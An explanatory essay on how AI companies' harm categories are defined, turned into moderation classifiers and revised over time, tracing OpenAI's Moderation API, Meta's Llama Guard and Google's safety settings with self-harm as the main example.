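# How Detectability and Product History Shape the Harm Categories of Deployed AI

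## What a harm taxonomy is and how a category becomes a classifier

A harm taxonomy is an organised list of categories of harmful content, use or outcome, with a definition for each. Companies that deploy AI systems use these lists to write rules for customers, train software to find violations and test their own models. Hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and weapons appear often, but the lists vary widely in size. *Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models*, a catalogue of 26 taxonomies, includes some with three categories and one with twenty.

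Somebody had to decide that eating disorders belong with cutting, or that a threat against an ethnic group is a different category from an insult. Companies also split, merge and drop categories, for reasons that are easier to understand after seeing how a category is put into use. Self-harm is a good example because it passes through every stage, from a line in a policy to a helpline number on a user's screen.

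### Four kinds of list

A company can have several harm lists at once, and they do different jobs.

A usage policy is the rules a company publishes on what people may not do with its AI. It binds users, who can lose access if they break it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, lists suicide, self-harm and disordered eating on one line. It also forbids academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and political campaigning.

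A moderation classifier is a model that scores text or images for how likely they are to fall in a harm category, and its label set is the list of categories it can score. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers one free to developers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists its thirteen labels, three of which concern self-harm. None concerns academic dishonesty or political campaigning, so the label set is far from a full implementation of the usage policy.

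Benchmarks also have hazard lists. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a chatbot test from MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium. The test covers twelve hazard categories, with 1,000 prompts for each in the official test set. The equal numbers allow fair comparison between categories but don't indicate how often each hazard comes up in real use. The designers left out hazards they considered "untestable", such as environmental impact, and they note that they did not develop the taxonomy to assess the risk of actual harm. Companies also keep internal test lists. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports results for "mental health" and "emotional reliance", neither of which has a label in the public classifier.

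Frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, also include short lists of severe risks in their safety frameworks. The catalogue of 26 taxonomies records early versions of two of these lists. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) listed cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had a similar list. Neither list includes self-harm. The frameworks cover what a model can do, and a single message from a distressed user is outside their scope.

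A category's absence from one of a company's lists is weak evidence that the company ignores that harm. The harm may be on another list, or the company may handle it without a classifier.

### From rule to action

The first step in turning a category into a classifier is to write a rule. OpenAI forbids promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and separately forbids exposing minors to graphic self-harm. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) put self-harm, disordered eating and compulsive exercise in a single bullet point. The current version has one bullet for suicide and self-harm and another for eating disorders, with examples such as requests for purging methods. Splitting a rule this way takes a few lines of text and need not change any software.

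A one-line rule does not settle hard cases, so the next stage is a labelling guide, which tells annotators, the people who label examples, how to decide whether an example belongs in the category. Under the AILUMINATE guide, a chatbot's answer fails if it enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm, which includes suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. An answer that gives information about the subject passes, as does one that encourages smoking or extreme sports, because harm is not the aim of those activities. General instructions narrow the category further. Annotators lean towards "benign" when a case is truly ambiguous, and they give fictional characters more latitude than the chatbot itself. They also judge the answer and not the prompt, so when a user announces a plan to hurt themselves, the exchange counts only if the chatbot's reply fails.

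Annotators then produce the labelled examples. For the data that MLCommons used to train its automatic evaluators, three raters marked each prompt and answer as violating or not, and the majority decided the label. A two-to-one vote produced the same label as a unanimous one, so the final labels don't show where raters disagreed. Annotator agreement, meaning how often different people give the same example the same label, can be modest even among specialists. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether replies on mental health, emotional reliance and suicide were desirable agreed 71–77% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two labels would agree about half the time, so the clinicians clearly shared a standard, though a loose one.

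A company whose annotators often disagree can clarify its guide, hire better-qualified annotators, divide the category or drop it. MLCommons tried the second approach for self-harm, commissioning psychiatrists at Stanford to find bad answers that ordinary annotators might miss. The same project developed an alternative method that grades prompts by the level of suicidal thinking they show. If MLCommons adopted it, a scale would replace the current yes-or-no label.

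Next, engineers train a classifier on the examples, and they can split the category again into separate labels. OpenAI's classifier has one label for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, a second for speakers who are harming themselves or intend to, and a third for encouragement and instructions. The distinction is useful because a person in danger and a dangerous text call for different responses. The first label is also broader than OpenAI's rule, since a novel that depicts a suicide can trigger it without promoting or facilitating self-harm. A user who confesses to cutting has not broken a rule either. Anthropic's policy similarly states that being blocked does not by itself mean that a user committed a violation.

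Categories can also disappear at this stage for one type of input. The classifier accepts images, but seven of its thirteen labels work only on text. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, the model returns a score of 0 for those seven when it receives an image alone, so the zero doesn't mean the image is free of those harms. The self-harm labels cover both text and images.

The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and a system flags content that scores above a chosen threshold. Developers can use OpenAI's ready-made flags or set their own thresholds, though OpenAI cautions that custom thresholds may need recalibrating as it upgrades the model. A developer who sets the self-harm threshold at 0.99 may come close to dropping the category, even though the published lists of categories don't change.

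The last stage is acting on what the classifier flags. OpenAI's suggestions to developers include filtering the content, sending it to a human reviewer and intervening with the account. For self-harm, the companies' own chatbots usually refer the user to help. Under Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm, automated detection brings up a banner with crisis services. It is also meant to detect people who are worried about someone else or are writing fiction with suicide as a central theme. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a similar arrangement, in which ChatGPT refers suicidal users to the 988 line in the United States and Samaritans in Britain. If users plan to harm others, their conversations go instead to human reviewers, who can ban the account.

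The action a classifier triggers affects how broad its category can be. A novelist who is shown a helpline banner by mistake loses very little, so Anthropic can use a broad category to trigger the banner. The same category would be indefensibly broad if it triggered a ban.

### Concept, construct and measure

Disputes over a category can be about what it should mean or whether the software detects it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate these questions using a framework adapted from measurement theory in the social sciences. They start with a background concept, the whole range of meanings people attach to a word. Someone then narrows it to an explicit definition, which social scientists often call a construct. Instruments such as annotation guidelines and classifiers put the construct into practice, and applying them to data produces measurements.

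Self-harm is a contested concept in this sense. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, distinguishes suicide from non-suicidal self-injury, whereas OpenAI's labels group both with eating disorders. The organisation also asks how developers can tell who needs help, which is a question about a person's state, while the category "content that depicts self-harm" describes text. A classifier could apply its labelling guide without error and still miss a user in crisis who never mentions self-harm directly. OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty, noting that the signals can be subtle and spread over many messages, so a label on any one message may miss them.

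An explicit construct lets people with no machine-learning background, including those the category is meant to protect, argue about the definition directly. Otherwise the choices are contained in a guide or a trained model, where outsiders can hardly examine them. Wallach and colleagues also observe that the process seldom runs in one direction, because feasibility and cost lead designers to go back and revise the definition. If annotators cannot agree on what counts as encouragement, for example, the easiest remedy may be to limit the definition to explicit instructions, so that the category covers less but keeps its name and its place on the list.

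### What rarity does to a classifier

Four quantities describe how well a classifier works at a given threshold. Prevalence is the share of real traffic that falls in the category. Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of everything else that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged items that truly belong, and it follows from the other three:

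precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. How much precision there is to begin with depends heavily on prevalence. In a random sample of OpenAI's traffic that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, reported, first released in 2022, self-harm made up 0.09% and sexual content 1.49%. Suppose a classifier handles both equally well, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. For every million messages, the results would be:

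| | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages truly in the category | 900 | 14,900 |
| Correctly flagged | 810 | 13,410 |
| Missed | 90 | 1,490 |
| Flagged by mistake | 9,991 | 9,851 |
| Precision | 7.5% | 58% |

Both columns have almost the same number of false alarms, but self-harm has about twelve for every true case, while sexual content has fewer than one. To raise self-harm precision to 58% at the same recall, engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.06%. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

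A rare category therefore needs a far better classifier than a common one, or else an action mild enough that mistakes do little damage. Its classifier also costs more to build, because at a prevalence of 0.09%, an annotator reading random messages would see one example in about 1,100. Splitting a category lowers precision further, because the parts are rarer than the whole. If self-harm were split into three equal, non-overlapping parts and the error rates stayed the same, precision for each part would fall to about 2.6%. Merging categories has the opposite effect. This arithmetic leaves out severity, however. The 90 missed messages may matter more than all the false alarms together, so a company could reasonably accept 7.5% precision.

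Precision and recall change with the threshold, so researchers often summarise them across all thresholds in one number, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). It runs from 0 to 1, and a classifier that scored items at random would get roughly the category's share of the test set. OpenAI's current figures, from tests in September 2024, are 0.950 for sexual content, 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm intent and 0.673 for self-harm instructions. The score for self-harm instructions suggests that a useful subdivision can be much harder to detect than its parent category. But these scores come from a public test set, and AUPRC, like precision, depends on prevalence, so it will be lower where self-harm is rarer than in that set.

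Prevalence in turn depends on how the harm is defined and whether messages or users are counted. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Neither figure can be compared with the earlier 0.09% to show a fall or a rise, because the earlier figure counted graphic descriptions and expressions of support for self-harm, in different traffic. The 0.15% is also a share of users rather than messages.

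### Five explanations

There are five main explanations for why the lists contain the categories they do. The first is that companies keep the categories that annotators can label consistently and classifiers can detect at an acceptable cost, and reshape or abandon the rest. The second is that AI companies inherited categories, definitions and data from earlier products, such as tools for moderating online comments. The third is that companies add or split categories after incidents, when a visible failure forces them to name a harm they had neglected or folded into a broader category. The fourth is that companies respond to pressure from customers and advertisers, who want certain content kept away from their brands, and from lawmakers, who attach penalties to it. The fifth is that companies work from a principled account of harm, and include a category because of what the harm does to people,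 whether or not anyone can yet detect it.

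## How the published category lists have changed since 2020

Each of these explanations has to fit the record of what companies changed. Three product lines have public lists that go back several versions: OpenAI's moderation tools, Meta's Llama Guard models, and Google's safety settings for developers. Their first versions were quite different. OpenAI's first tool had no harm categories, only levels of severity.

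### OpenAI

In 2020 OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, an early large language model, through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. It later offered them a content filter. According to a reply in *How does the content filter work?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the filter sorted text into "safe", "sensitive" and "unsafe" and erred on the side of caution. OpenAI's documentation described sensitive text as text about politics, religion or protected groups. Unsafe text could be profane, hateful or sexual, and developers could not tell which from the label.

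The single scale made mistakes hard to diagnose. In another forum thread, *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output*, a developer asked why the filter had labelled a harmless text containing animal names as unsafe. The filter's confidence was 70.2%, which the developer had compared with a cut-off of about 70.1% (a log probability of −0.355). Another user replied that the developer had applied the rule backwards and the text was fine, but neither had a category definition to check the result against.

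On 10 August 2022, OpenAI moved from classifying text by severity to classifying it by subject matter. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the Moderation endpoint, a free service that scored text for sexual content, hate, violence and the promotion of self-harm. Unlike the existing tool, it gave developers a separate result for each harm, although SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI improves its AI-powered content filter and makes it free to use* (2022) presented it as a major update of that tool.

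The technical paper on the classifier shows that the underlying taxonomy was more detailed than the public list. Markov and colleagues had five top-level categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They divided the first three into levels. Sexual content, for instance, ranged from medical and educational material, which they did not count as undesired, through erotica and depictions of acts that could be illegal, to content involving minors. They trained the model to predict eight categories: the five top-level ones and the most severe level of each of the first three. The taxonomy had a level for depictions of illegal sexual acts between adults, but the product still has no separate label for them.

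Markov and colleagues gave two reasons for using severity levels. A call to kill the members of a group can have different repercussions from a statement that they are dishonest, so one label for both would lose information about severity. Levels also reduced disagreement among annotators.

OpenAI gave developers seven of the eight categories because it was still improving the eighth, harassment. In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a forum user compared the two tools on a crude insult aimed at nobody. The old filter labelled it unsafe, while the new endpoint gave it low scores in every category and did not flag it. The user concluded that the new tool did not detect generally offensive content. This was one person's test, but it fits the published list, which had labels for hatred of a protected group and for violence but none for plain abuse.

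OpenAI filled the gap at some point in the next two years. An undated copy of its guide on a Chinese-language site, *适度*, still has a single self-harm label and no harassment label. By September 2024 the classifier had eleven labels, with the addition of harassment, threatening harassment, self-harm intent and self-harm instructions. OpenAI's announcements of 2022 and 2024 do not explain why it split the self-harm label or why it added harassment when it did.

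Adding the harassment category also changed the definition of hate. In the older copy, that definition ends with the list of protected characteristics. The current one adds that hateful content aimed at other groups, such as chess players, is harassment. The hate label kept its name, but annotators and developers now had a written rule for hateful content that didn't belong under it.

OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (26 September 2024) introduced a classifier with two more labels. "Illicit" covers instructions or advice on wrongdoing, such as "how to shoplift", and "illicit/violent" covers wrongdoing that also involves violence. The current guide extends the second label to obtaining a weapon. These labels differ from most of the older ones, which concern what a text expresses or depicts. Polite, factual instructions can be illicit without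 being hateful, sexual or violent in tone.

OpenAI attributed the upgrade as a whole to the growing volume and variety of content as more AI applications reached a very large scale. It did not say why wrongdoing needed its own labels, or why it added them in 2024.

The same release extended six labels to images: both violence labels, all three self-harm labels and the general sexual one. Sexual content involving minors remained text-only. OpenAI said it was working to extend image support to more categories, but in late November 2026 it still listed the same six, and the thirteen labels had not changed. OpenAI's *Changelog* records no new category between late May and early November 2026, but it does show that since 4 June developers have been able to request moderation scores together with a generated answer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the older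 text-only models.

However, OpenAI released a second classifier, with its own categories, to detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. Only approved organisations can use the tool, and OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected material to the general classifier. Newsroom America reported in *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) that the tool also has a separate signal for whether an image may be AI-generated, which OpenAI described as a first among broadly available classifiers.

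OpenAI published much more about this classifier than it did about any of the thirteen labels when it introduced them. It estimated that the new tool would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, which would roughly double precision. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed the accompanying model card, a document that describes a model's data, performance and limits. They also pointed out that, according to the card, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. The card (OpenAI, 2026) has a section on additional internal signals for severe subcategories, so here too the company seems to use finer divisions than it offers to customers.

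The category names on the main list have changed less than their definitions. The 2022 paper defined self-harm content as a graphic description of self-harm or support for it, whereas the current label covers any content that "depicts" it. The paper excluded neutral depictions of violence in context, but the current label covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. OpenAI's example is a frame from a war film, which scores about 0.86. Some of these differences may be in wording rather than in what the classifier flags, because the paper and the developer guide are different kinds of document.

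### Meta's Llama Guard

Meta released Llama Guard, a guard model that developers can download and run themselves, in December 2023. A guard model is a language model trained to judge whether prompts and answers are safe and to name the category of any violation. The original version of Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, guns and illegal weapons, regulated or controlled substances, and self-harm.

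Llama Guard 2 followed in April 2024 with eleven, and only self-harm and sexual content came through with roughly the same names. Meta adopted most of the hazard list of MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILUMINATE test, and said that it wanted to support the emergence of industry standards. The new list was more than an extension of the old one:

- Guns and drugs lost their separate categories. Both went into non-violent crimes, together with fraud, theft and hacking.
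- Violence and hate, which had shared a category, separated into violent crimes and hate.
- Sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation each gained a category, so that sexual content could be limited to erotica.
- Indiscriminate weapons, privacy, intellectual property and specialised advice were new. The weapons category covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear arms and large explosives, while specialised advice covers financial, medical and legal matters.

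Counting categories therefore misses some of the change. A developer who used the first version to block questions about buying a gun would find them under non-violent crimes in the second, and could no longer use the label to tell them apart from drug offences. Most of the new categories also cover particular crimes or kinds of advice, whereas the first version mixed crimes with topics.

Meta left two MLCommons hazards, defamation and elections, out of Llama Guard 2. It explained in the model card that a model needs up-to-date facts to judge whether a statement about a person or a voting procedure is false, and it recommended other tools for this. Three months later, in July 2024, Meta added both hazards to Llama Guard 3. It repeated the warning about factual knowledge in the new model card, but described the model as a reasonable baseline for general use.

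Llama Guard 3 also had a fourteenth category, code interpreter abuse, which was not on the MLCommons list. It covers attempts to misuse tools that let a language model write and run programs, for example by overloading the computer or breaking out of the protected environment in which the programs run. Meta released Llama Guard 3 alongside Llama 3.1, a family of language models that could use such tools, and said it had designed the guard model to support those capabilities. This category is therefore tied unusually directly to a product feature. Two versions from September 2024, one for devices with limited computing power and one for images, had only the thirteen MLCommons categories.

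Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, accepts both text and images and keeps the same fourteen categories, so most of the reorganisation happened between December 2023 and July 2024.

### Google's safety settings

Google's lists are shorter, and their categories serve as settings as well as labels. Developers who build on Google's models can choose, for each category, how likely a text must be to fall in it before Google blocks the text. Google blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, whatever the developer chooses, so child safety is not among the settings.

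The interface for PaLM, the language model that Google opened to developers in 2023, had six harm categories: derogatory, toxic, sexual, violent, medical and dangerous. Google launched the interface for PaLM's successor, Gemini, in December 2023 with four: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit and dangerous content. Violence and medical advice no longer had their own settings for developers to adjust, though the "dangerous" category is broad enough to include the worst of both, since it covers content that promotes or facilitates harmful acts.

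The two remaining changes were partly changes of name. Google's Gemini guide defined harassment as negative or harmful comments about identity or protected attributes, which was the PaLM guide's definition of "derogatory". The guide defined hate speech as rude, disrespectful or profane content, the old definition of "toxic". These definitions are nearly the reverse of OpenAI's, under which attacks on a protected group are hate and other abuse is harassment. Google's documentation for Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses, used the identity-based definition for hate speech instead, so the same name could refer to different categories even in guides from one company.

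In 2024 Google added a fifth setting, civic integrity, for queries about elections. It started with a stricter default than the other four. Google later switched the filter off by default for newer models, and in 2025, about a year after adding the category, marked it as deprecated, meaning that developers should stop using it. In the reference for the Gemini interface, Google directed them to a separate option for answers on civic topics.

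Google also changed its default filter settings without altering the list of categories. For the Gemini 1.5 models it released in September 2024, it stopped applying the adjustable filters by default so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them. All the categories remained available, but developers now had to turn the filters on themselves.

### The changes in one table

The table lists only changes to the categories, not changes to thresholds, defaults or input types. "None given" means that the company gave no reason for the change in the announcement or developer documentation, though it may have had one.

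| Date | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI moves from three severity levels to seven harm labels | To help developers prevent misuse; sublevels capture severity and reduce annotator disagreement |
| Between August 2022 and September 2024 | OpenAI adds harassment and threatening harassment | None given for the timing; in 2022 the category was "under further improvement" |
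| Between August 2022 and September 2024 | OpenAI adds self-harm intent and self-harm instructions | None given |
| December 2023 | Google replaces six PaLM categories with four for Gemini | None given |
| April 2024 | Meta reorganises Llama Guard from six categories into eleven | To support industry standards; defamation and elections left out because they require current facts |
| July 2024 | Meta adds defamation and elections | To match the MLCommons list |
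| July 2024 | Meta adds code interpreter abuse | To support the tool use of Llama 3.1 |
| 2024 | Google adds civic integrity | None given |
| September 2024 | OpenAI adds illicit and violent illicit conduct | Growth in the volume and variety of content, given for the whole upgrade |
| 2025 | Google deprecates civic integrity | None given; developers directed to another option |
| November 2026 | OpenAI releases a separate classifier for child sexual abuse images | To help prevent, detect and respond to abuse |

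### What has stayed and what has moved

Hate and sexual content are the most stable categories. All three companies have had some version of each throughout, except during OpenAI's period with severity levels. Google has, however, changed which category names its definitions appear under. Self-harm has been on every Llama Guard list and on OpenAI's since 2022, but Google has never given it a separate setting.

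OpenAI, Meta and Google have all listed violence as a harm, but they have categorized it differently. OpenAI has kept it as a separate category. Meta first combined it with hate, then redefined it as violent crime, which covers enabling or endorsing an offence but not merely depicting one. Google had a violence setting for PaLM and dropped it for Gemini. A gory scene in a novel would fall under OpenAI's current violence label but not obviously under Meta's.

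Elections have been the least stable category. Meta left them out in April 2024 and included them in July. Google added a civic integrity category in 2024 and withdrew it in 2025. OpenAI's classifier has never had a label for elections. Google and Meta moved in opposite directions on professional advice. Google dropped its medical setting in December 2023, and Meta introduced a category that included medical advice in April 2024.

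OpenAI and Meta have mostly added categories. OpenAI went from seven categories to eleven, then thirteen, and has not removed a label from its main classifier since 2022. Meta went from six to eleven, then fourteen, though it lost two separate categories along the way. Google went from six to four, rose to five and returned to four. A longer list does not necessarily cover more harm, because some additions divide material that an existing label already caught. For example, OpenAI added a label for self-harm instructions, but its general self-harm label already covers content that encourages self-harm.

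The companies also divide their categories differently. OpenAI usually separates a severe form from the general one, as with threatening hate or graphic violence, but its two self-harm sublabels mark different kinds of content rather than degrees of severity. Meta separates offences by type and has no severity levels. Google leaves severity out of its category names and lets developers decide how cautious to be.

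Companies gave a reason specific to the categories for five of the eleven changes in the table. For a sixth, OpenAI's illicit labels, the company gave a reason only for the upgrade as a whole, and companies gave no reason for the other five. Meta explained all three of its changes, OpenAI two of five and Google none of three. These proportions depend on how the changes are grouped, and counting each new category separately would give Meta's reorganisation far more weight. The published reasons are also brief. For example, Meta said it adopted the MLCommons list to support a common standard, but that does not explain why the list has the categories it does.

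## The view that categories follow what can be labelled and detected

Meta left defamation and elections out of Llama Guard 2 because a model without current facts cannot tell a false statement from a true one, not because of how much harm they cause. According to the detectability view, most harm lists took shape this way, even where the company gave no reason. A category is of little use unless annotators can agree on which examples belong in it and a classifier can find them at an acceptable cost. Companies define harms that fail this test more narrowly, fold them into a category that is easier to recognise, or drop them from the list.

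Categories can end up following detectability without anyone intending it. Suppose a team picks ten categories purely for the harm they do, trains a classifier for each, and releases the seven that work. Its public list will look as if it had been chosen for detectability, and anyone who copies the list will copy that selection too. A weak classifier for a rare harm produces mostly false alarms, so the team may well prefer to have no classifier for that harm.

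If the view is right, we would expect companies to release the categories they detect well and hold back those they detect badly. We would also expect them to split categories where that helps annotators, and to move definitions towards things a reader can see in the text itself. The strongest evidence against the view would be a category that a company kept and spent money on even though it could barely detect it.

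### Categories written for annotators

OpenAI's 2022 moderation paper is the fullest account by a company of how it built its list of harm categories, and much of it supports the view. Markov and colleagues begin by observing that there was no clear and widely accepted categorisation of undesired content. They write that a framework usually has to settle many corner cases before annotators agree with one another.

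They settled some of these in their levels for hate and violence. The most severe level of hate is hateful content that threatens a group or calls for violence, with derogatory stereotypes below it. Two harmless levels cover neutral statements that mention a group's identity and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. The levels for violence run from extremely graphic material, through threats and support for violence, down to neutral depictions in context.

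Including a harmless level in a list of harms helps annotators. An annotator who meets a slur quoted in a news report has a label for it, and doesn't have to decide alone whether quotation excuses it. Levels reduce disagreement in this way, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for having them. Markov and colleagues also tried to make the categories as mutually exclusive as possible to reduce ambiguity, although a text could still carry several labels. Harms often overlap in life, and the preference for separate categories comes from the needs of labelling.

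OpenAI kept revising the instructions after labelling began. It held regular calibration sessions to discuss ambiguous cases and cases where outside annotators and its own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and more examples. Its audits could not rely on the overall rate of agreement, because about 97% of randomly sampled traffic was safe. An annotator who marked everything safe would have agreed with the auditor about 97% of the time. For each category, auditors therefore checked ten samples that annotators had labelled undesired and ten that the model rated more than 50% likely to belong to the category, then calculated a score that combines precision and recall. When a category scored poorly, Markov and colleagues describe retraining the annotators but do not mention dropping the category.

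They acknowledge that the company fitted its categories to the examples it had. Much of the data came from a US-centric context, they write, and "the taxonomy was designed to best fit this data". The level for sexual acts that could be illegal followed American law most closely, and only about 5% of the training samples were in a language other than English. But they don't say which categories would have come out differently with Indian or Brazilian data, and their statement about the taxonomy may mean only that the definitions reflect American usage.

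### Making a rare harm detectable

Labelling random traffic is a slow way to find rare harms, so OpenAI used active learning, in which the current version of a classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. The classifier scored a large random sample of traffic. OpenAI then chose some texts from the sample at random, so that part of the training data still resembled ordinary use. It chose others because they scored above a threshold for some category, or because they scored close to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

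To measure the benefit, Markov and colleagues trained one series of models with active learning and another with random sampling. Both began with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, the current model scored 500,000 pieces of traffic, and annotators labelled about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or roughly 37 and two examples in a batch of 2,000. Across categories, active learning multiplied the share by between about 10, for sexual content involving minors, and 22, for threatening hate.

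Active learning needs a classifier that already works a little, and OpenAI had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence to start from. It therefore had GPT-3 write examples. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the kind of text, the writing level and a random word to include, such as "camera". It also told GPT-3 not to use the phrase "self-harm", presumably so that the classifier would learn more than the phrase. OpenAI used these examples to train the first version of the classifier and to train annotators. For subcategories that remained scarce after several rounds of active learning, it prompted GPT-3 with real examples and sent the output to annotators.

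The table shows these results beside the list OpenAI released in August 2022. The AUPRC figures were measured on production traffic. The first is for a model trained only on about 90,000 public examples, and the second is for a model also trained on 69,000 synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic.

| Category | Share of random sample | Share with active learning | AUPRC, public data only | AUPRC, all data | Released in 2022 |
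|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 0.698 | 0.943 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 0.592 | 0.911 | Yes |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 0.417 | 0.843 | Yes |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.393 | 0.851 | Yes |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 0.490 | 0.640 | Yes |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 0.165 | 0.443 | Yes |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 0.063 | 0.621 | Yes |
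| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 0.258 | 0.453 | No |

The detectability view explains self-harm worst. With public data alone, the classifier scored 0.063 on self-harm, by far the lowest figure in the table. A company that chose its categories by detectability would have dropped self-harm first. OpenAI instead created synthetic examples, searched its traffic for more and paid people to label them, until the score was ten times as high. Nearly all of the measured rise came with the labelled traffic, since the 69,000 synthetic examples on their own lifted the score only to 0.086. But OpenAI had written that set mainly to correct errors about hate, so the figure is weak evidence of how much the synthetic self-harm examples helped.

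A defender of the view can fairly answer that self-harm passed the test in the end, because the drawbacks of detecting it proved acceptable. But this answer weakens the view considerably, since the drawbacks a company will accept depend on how much it wants the category, and detectability cannot explain why OpenAI wanted this one so badly.

These figures also show that a rare category can be easier to detect than a common one. Threatening hate was the rarest category in the random sample and has one of the best scores, while harassment was the second most common and has one of the worst. More examples of harassment would presumably have helped, but a shortage does not look like the main reason for its poor score.

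### Why OpenAI held back harassment

OpenAI released seven categories while it kept working on harassment. The detectability view doesn't easily explain this decision, though it appears to at first, because one of the released categories, graphic violence, had a slightly lower score than harassment (0.443 against 0.453).

The gap is too small to support a strong conclusion either way. Both figures are averages over three training runs of experimental models, which may differ from the model OpenAI shipped. Markov and colleagues also tried a training method meant to help a model apply what it learns from public text to real traffic. With that method, graphic violence scored higher than harassment, at 0.533 against 0.482. On their public test set, harassment again scored higher, at 0.619 against 0.606. If OpenAI had a private rule that a category must score above 0.5 on real traffic, the improved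 models' results would fit it, but the paper mentions no such rule. The safest reading is that these were the two weakest categories and that OpenAI treated them differently.

One possible reason is that graphic violence is the severe level of a broader category, violence, which OpenAI released at the same time and detected better. If the graphic label misses a text, the general label may still catch it, so a weak sublabel does limited damage. Harassment had no broader category that could catch what its label missed.

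The definitions also differ in how easily an annotator can apply them from the text alone. A reader can judge from the text whether a description of an injury is extremely graphic. OpenAI defined harassment as content that "may be used to torment or annoy individuals in real life", which depends on how somebody uses the text. "I saw you at the bus stop again" could be a friendly message or one of dozens from a stalker. An annotator who sees only that line has to guess, and a classifier trained on the resulting labels will learn those guesses.

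OpenAI may also have needed to work out how to separate harassment from hate. It later added a line about chess players to its definition of hate, which suggests that at least some of the improvement was to the wording. Commercial caution could also have been a factor, because insults are common in games, fiction and banter, and customers would have noticed a filter that kept flagging them.

The classifier's score therefore does not explain the decision, but a broader version of the view might. On that version, a category must be clear enough to label before the score matters. Checking this would require the audit results for each category, which OpenAI collected but did not publish. In any case, the difficulty only delayed the category, by up to two years.

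### Thirteen hazards and seven tests

A benchmark is a cleaner test of this view because its designers can name a hazard without having to detect it in live traffic. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal et al., 2024) names thirteen hazard categories and provides tests for seven of them: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and hate.

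The group chose thirteen hazard categories, each of which had to meet at least one of three criteria: wide international recognition as illegal, a heightened risk to society, or a heightened risk to individuals. None of these criteria refers to measurement. The group drew up the list over ten weeks, after interviewing twelve experts from civil society and reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies. Practical considerations came in at the next step, when the group refined the definitions by writing prompts for them.

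The six hazards without tests were specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content. Vidgen and colleagues cite only "feasibility constraints" for leaving them out and do not say what was infeasible. The obstacles are easy to guess for most of the six. Elections and defamation require current facts, which Meta's model lacked. Privacy depends on whether a fact about someone is already public, and intellectual property depends on who owns a text. The way the group wrote prompts probably mattered too. They combined short phrases for harmful activities with templates such as "How do I …?", which work better for scams than for libel.

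Sexual content doesn't fit this explanation. OpenAI's classifier detected it better than any other category, and Llama Guard, the model that scored answers for version 0.5, already had a category for it. A more likely reason is that sexual content between adults is harmless in many products. The next version put it in a group of "contextual" hazards that testers may leave out.

A test could be feasible without being accurate. To check Llama Guard, three annotators judged 1,320 answers, 660 of which the model had flagged as unsafe. The annotators found only 358 of those unsafe, so almost half of the flags were wrong. Vidgen and colleagues considered this good enough for a trial version. If they had required highly accurate detection, some of the seven tests might have been dropped too.

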